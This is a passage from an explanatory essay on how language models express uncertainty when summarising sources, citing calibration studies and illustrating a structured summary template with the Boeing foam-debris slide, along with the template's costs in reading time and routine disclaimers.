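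GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 when it had to describe how uncertain each prediction was. Like the other models, it kept to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". The low score probably overstates the problem, because the scoring penalised models for leaving phrases unused and none of the predictions was very uncertain. For a typical prediction of about 45%, the 95% range ran from 32% to 59% in the least certain case and from 42% to 48% in the most certain, so "completely uncertain" would have been a poor description of either. When the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of the predictions, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

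When models hedge, the same phrase can mean different things in different tasks. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* calculated the average confidence of 13 models when they used phrases such as "I think". On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's averages from one set of questions were off by 0.11 for new questions from the same set and by 0.26 for questions from other sets. A user who had learned how confident the model was when it said "probably" in one subject could not rely on that in another.

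The choice between one hedge and another carried little information. For many models, the ranking of phrases by confidence looked stable across tasks mostly because sentences without a hedge were consistently the most confident. When the researchers left those sentences out, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

Converting words to numbers introduces another error. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions conveyed, and the models tended to give higher figures than people had in 20 earlier studies. A model that turned a radiologist's "possible" into a percentage might therefore overstate the risk. It is safer for a summary to copy the source's word, along with the source's official range for that word if it has one.

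### An illustration: the Boeing slide in a template

A template gives the model a separate field for each kind of information. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) recommends predefined fields to reduce omissions. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a design for summarising health records, has fixed sections and tells the model to state where relevant information is uncertain or unavailable. Its designers also propose linking each statement to the supporting part of the record, but have not yet validated this.

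The example below is an illustration, not a model's output. It uses the content of the Boeing slide. A one-line summary that followed the slide's title might read:

> Tests indicate that the damage model overestimates how deeply debris penetrates the tiles.

That is true of the tests and useless for the flight. A template could present the same slide like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judgement | These tests cannot show whether the foam did serious damage to the tiles |
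| Likelihood | Not stated, except that penetration is "possible at sufficient mass and velocity" |
| Confidence | Not stated |
| Conditions | The model overpredicted penetration in tests with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches |
| Unknowns | Whether it also does so for foam of 1,920 cubic inches |
| Source passage | "Flight condition is significantly outside of test database" |

The two fields marked "Not stated" show a manager what to ask the engineers. A model that had to give an answer in every field might write "unlikely" beside likelihood, so its instructions should allow it to write "Not stated" instead.

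The first field is the hardest to get right. A model that copied the slide's title into it would repeat the original fault. Zyskind's results suggest asking for the judgement separately from the rest of the form, after the model has checked the evidence.

The "unknowns" field can list gaps that the source mentions or implies, but only someone who knows the shuttle would notice that the slide left out the carbon panels.

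### What a template costs

The template is about five times as long as the one-line summary. For a report with 20 findings, it would run to about 1,300 words, which might be longer than the report itself. If a doctor took 15 seconds longer to read each template than a single line, reading 200 findings a day would take an extra 50 minutes. Longer explanations can also mislead readers, as Steyvers and colleagues found.

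Using the template for only one finding in ten would reduce the extra time to five minutes. But then a person or program has to choose which findings get it, and a wrong choice hides a caveat just as an ordinary summary does. Users could help by saying what they have to decide and what harm a mistake would do.

Templates also encourage routine disclaimers. A model that must fill in a "conditions" field can write "results may vary" every time, and readers will soon stop reading that field. One way to catch this is to ask whether the entry would fit a different finding equally well, as "results may vary" would. An entry like "2 of 40 leaked below 5 °C" fits only the cold test.

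Prompts that ask for caution don't necessarily add needless hedges. When Du and colleagues used instructions to keep hedged statements hedged, 2% or less of the surviving findings were hedged too much. But even with all three instructions, the models that Belem and colleagues tested made about a fifth of paraphrases less certain than their sources.

Some people will read only the first line, so it has to include any condition that would change their decision. "Of 40 new seals tested below 5 °C, 2 leaked" is only three words longer than "Of 200 new seals tested, 2 leaked", and an engineer who read only the longer version would still inspect the pump.
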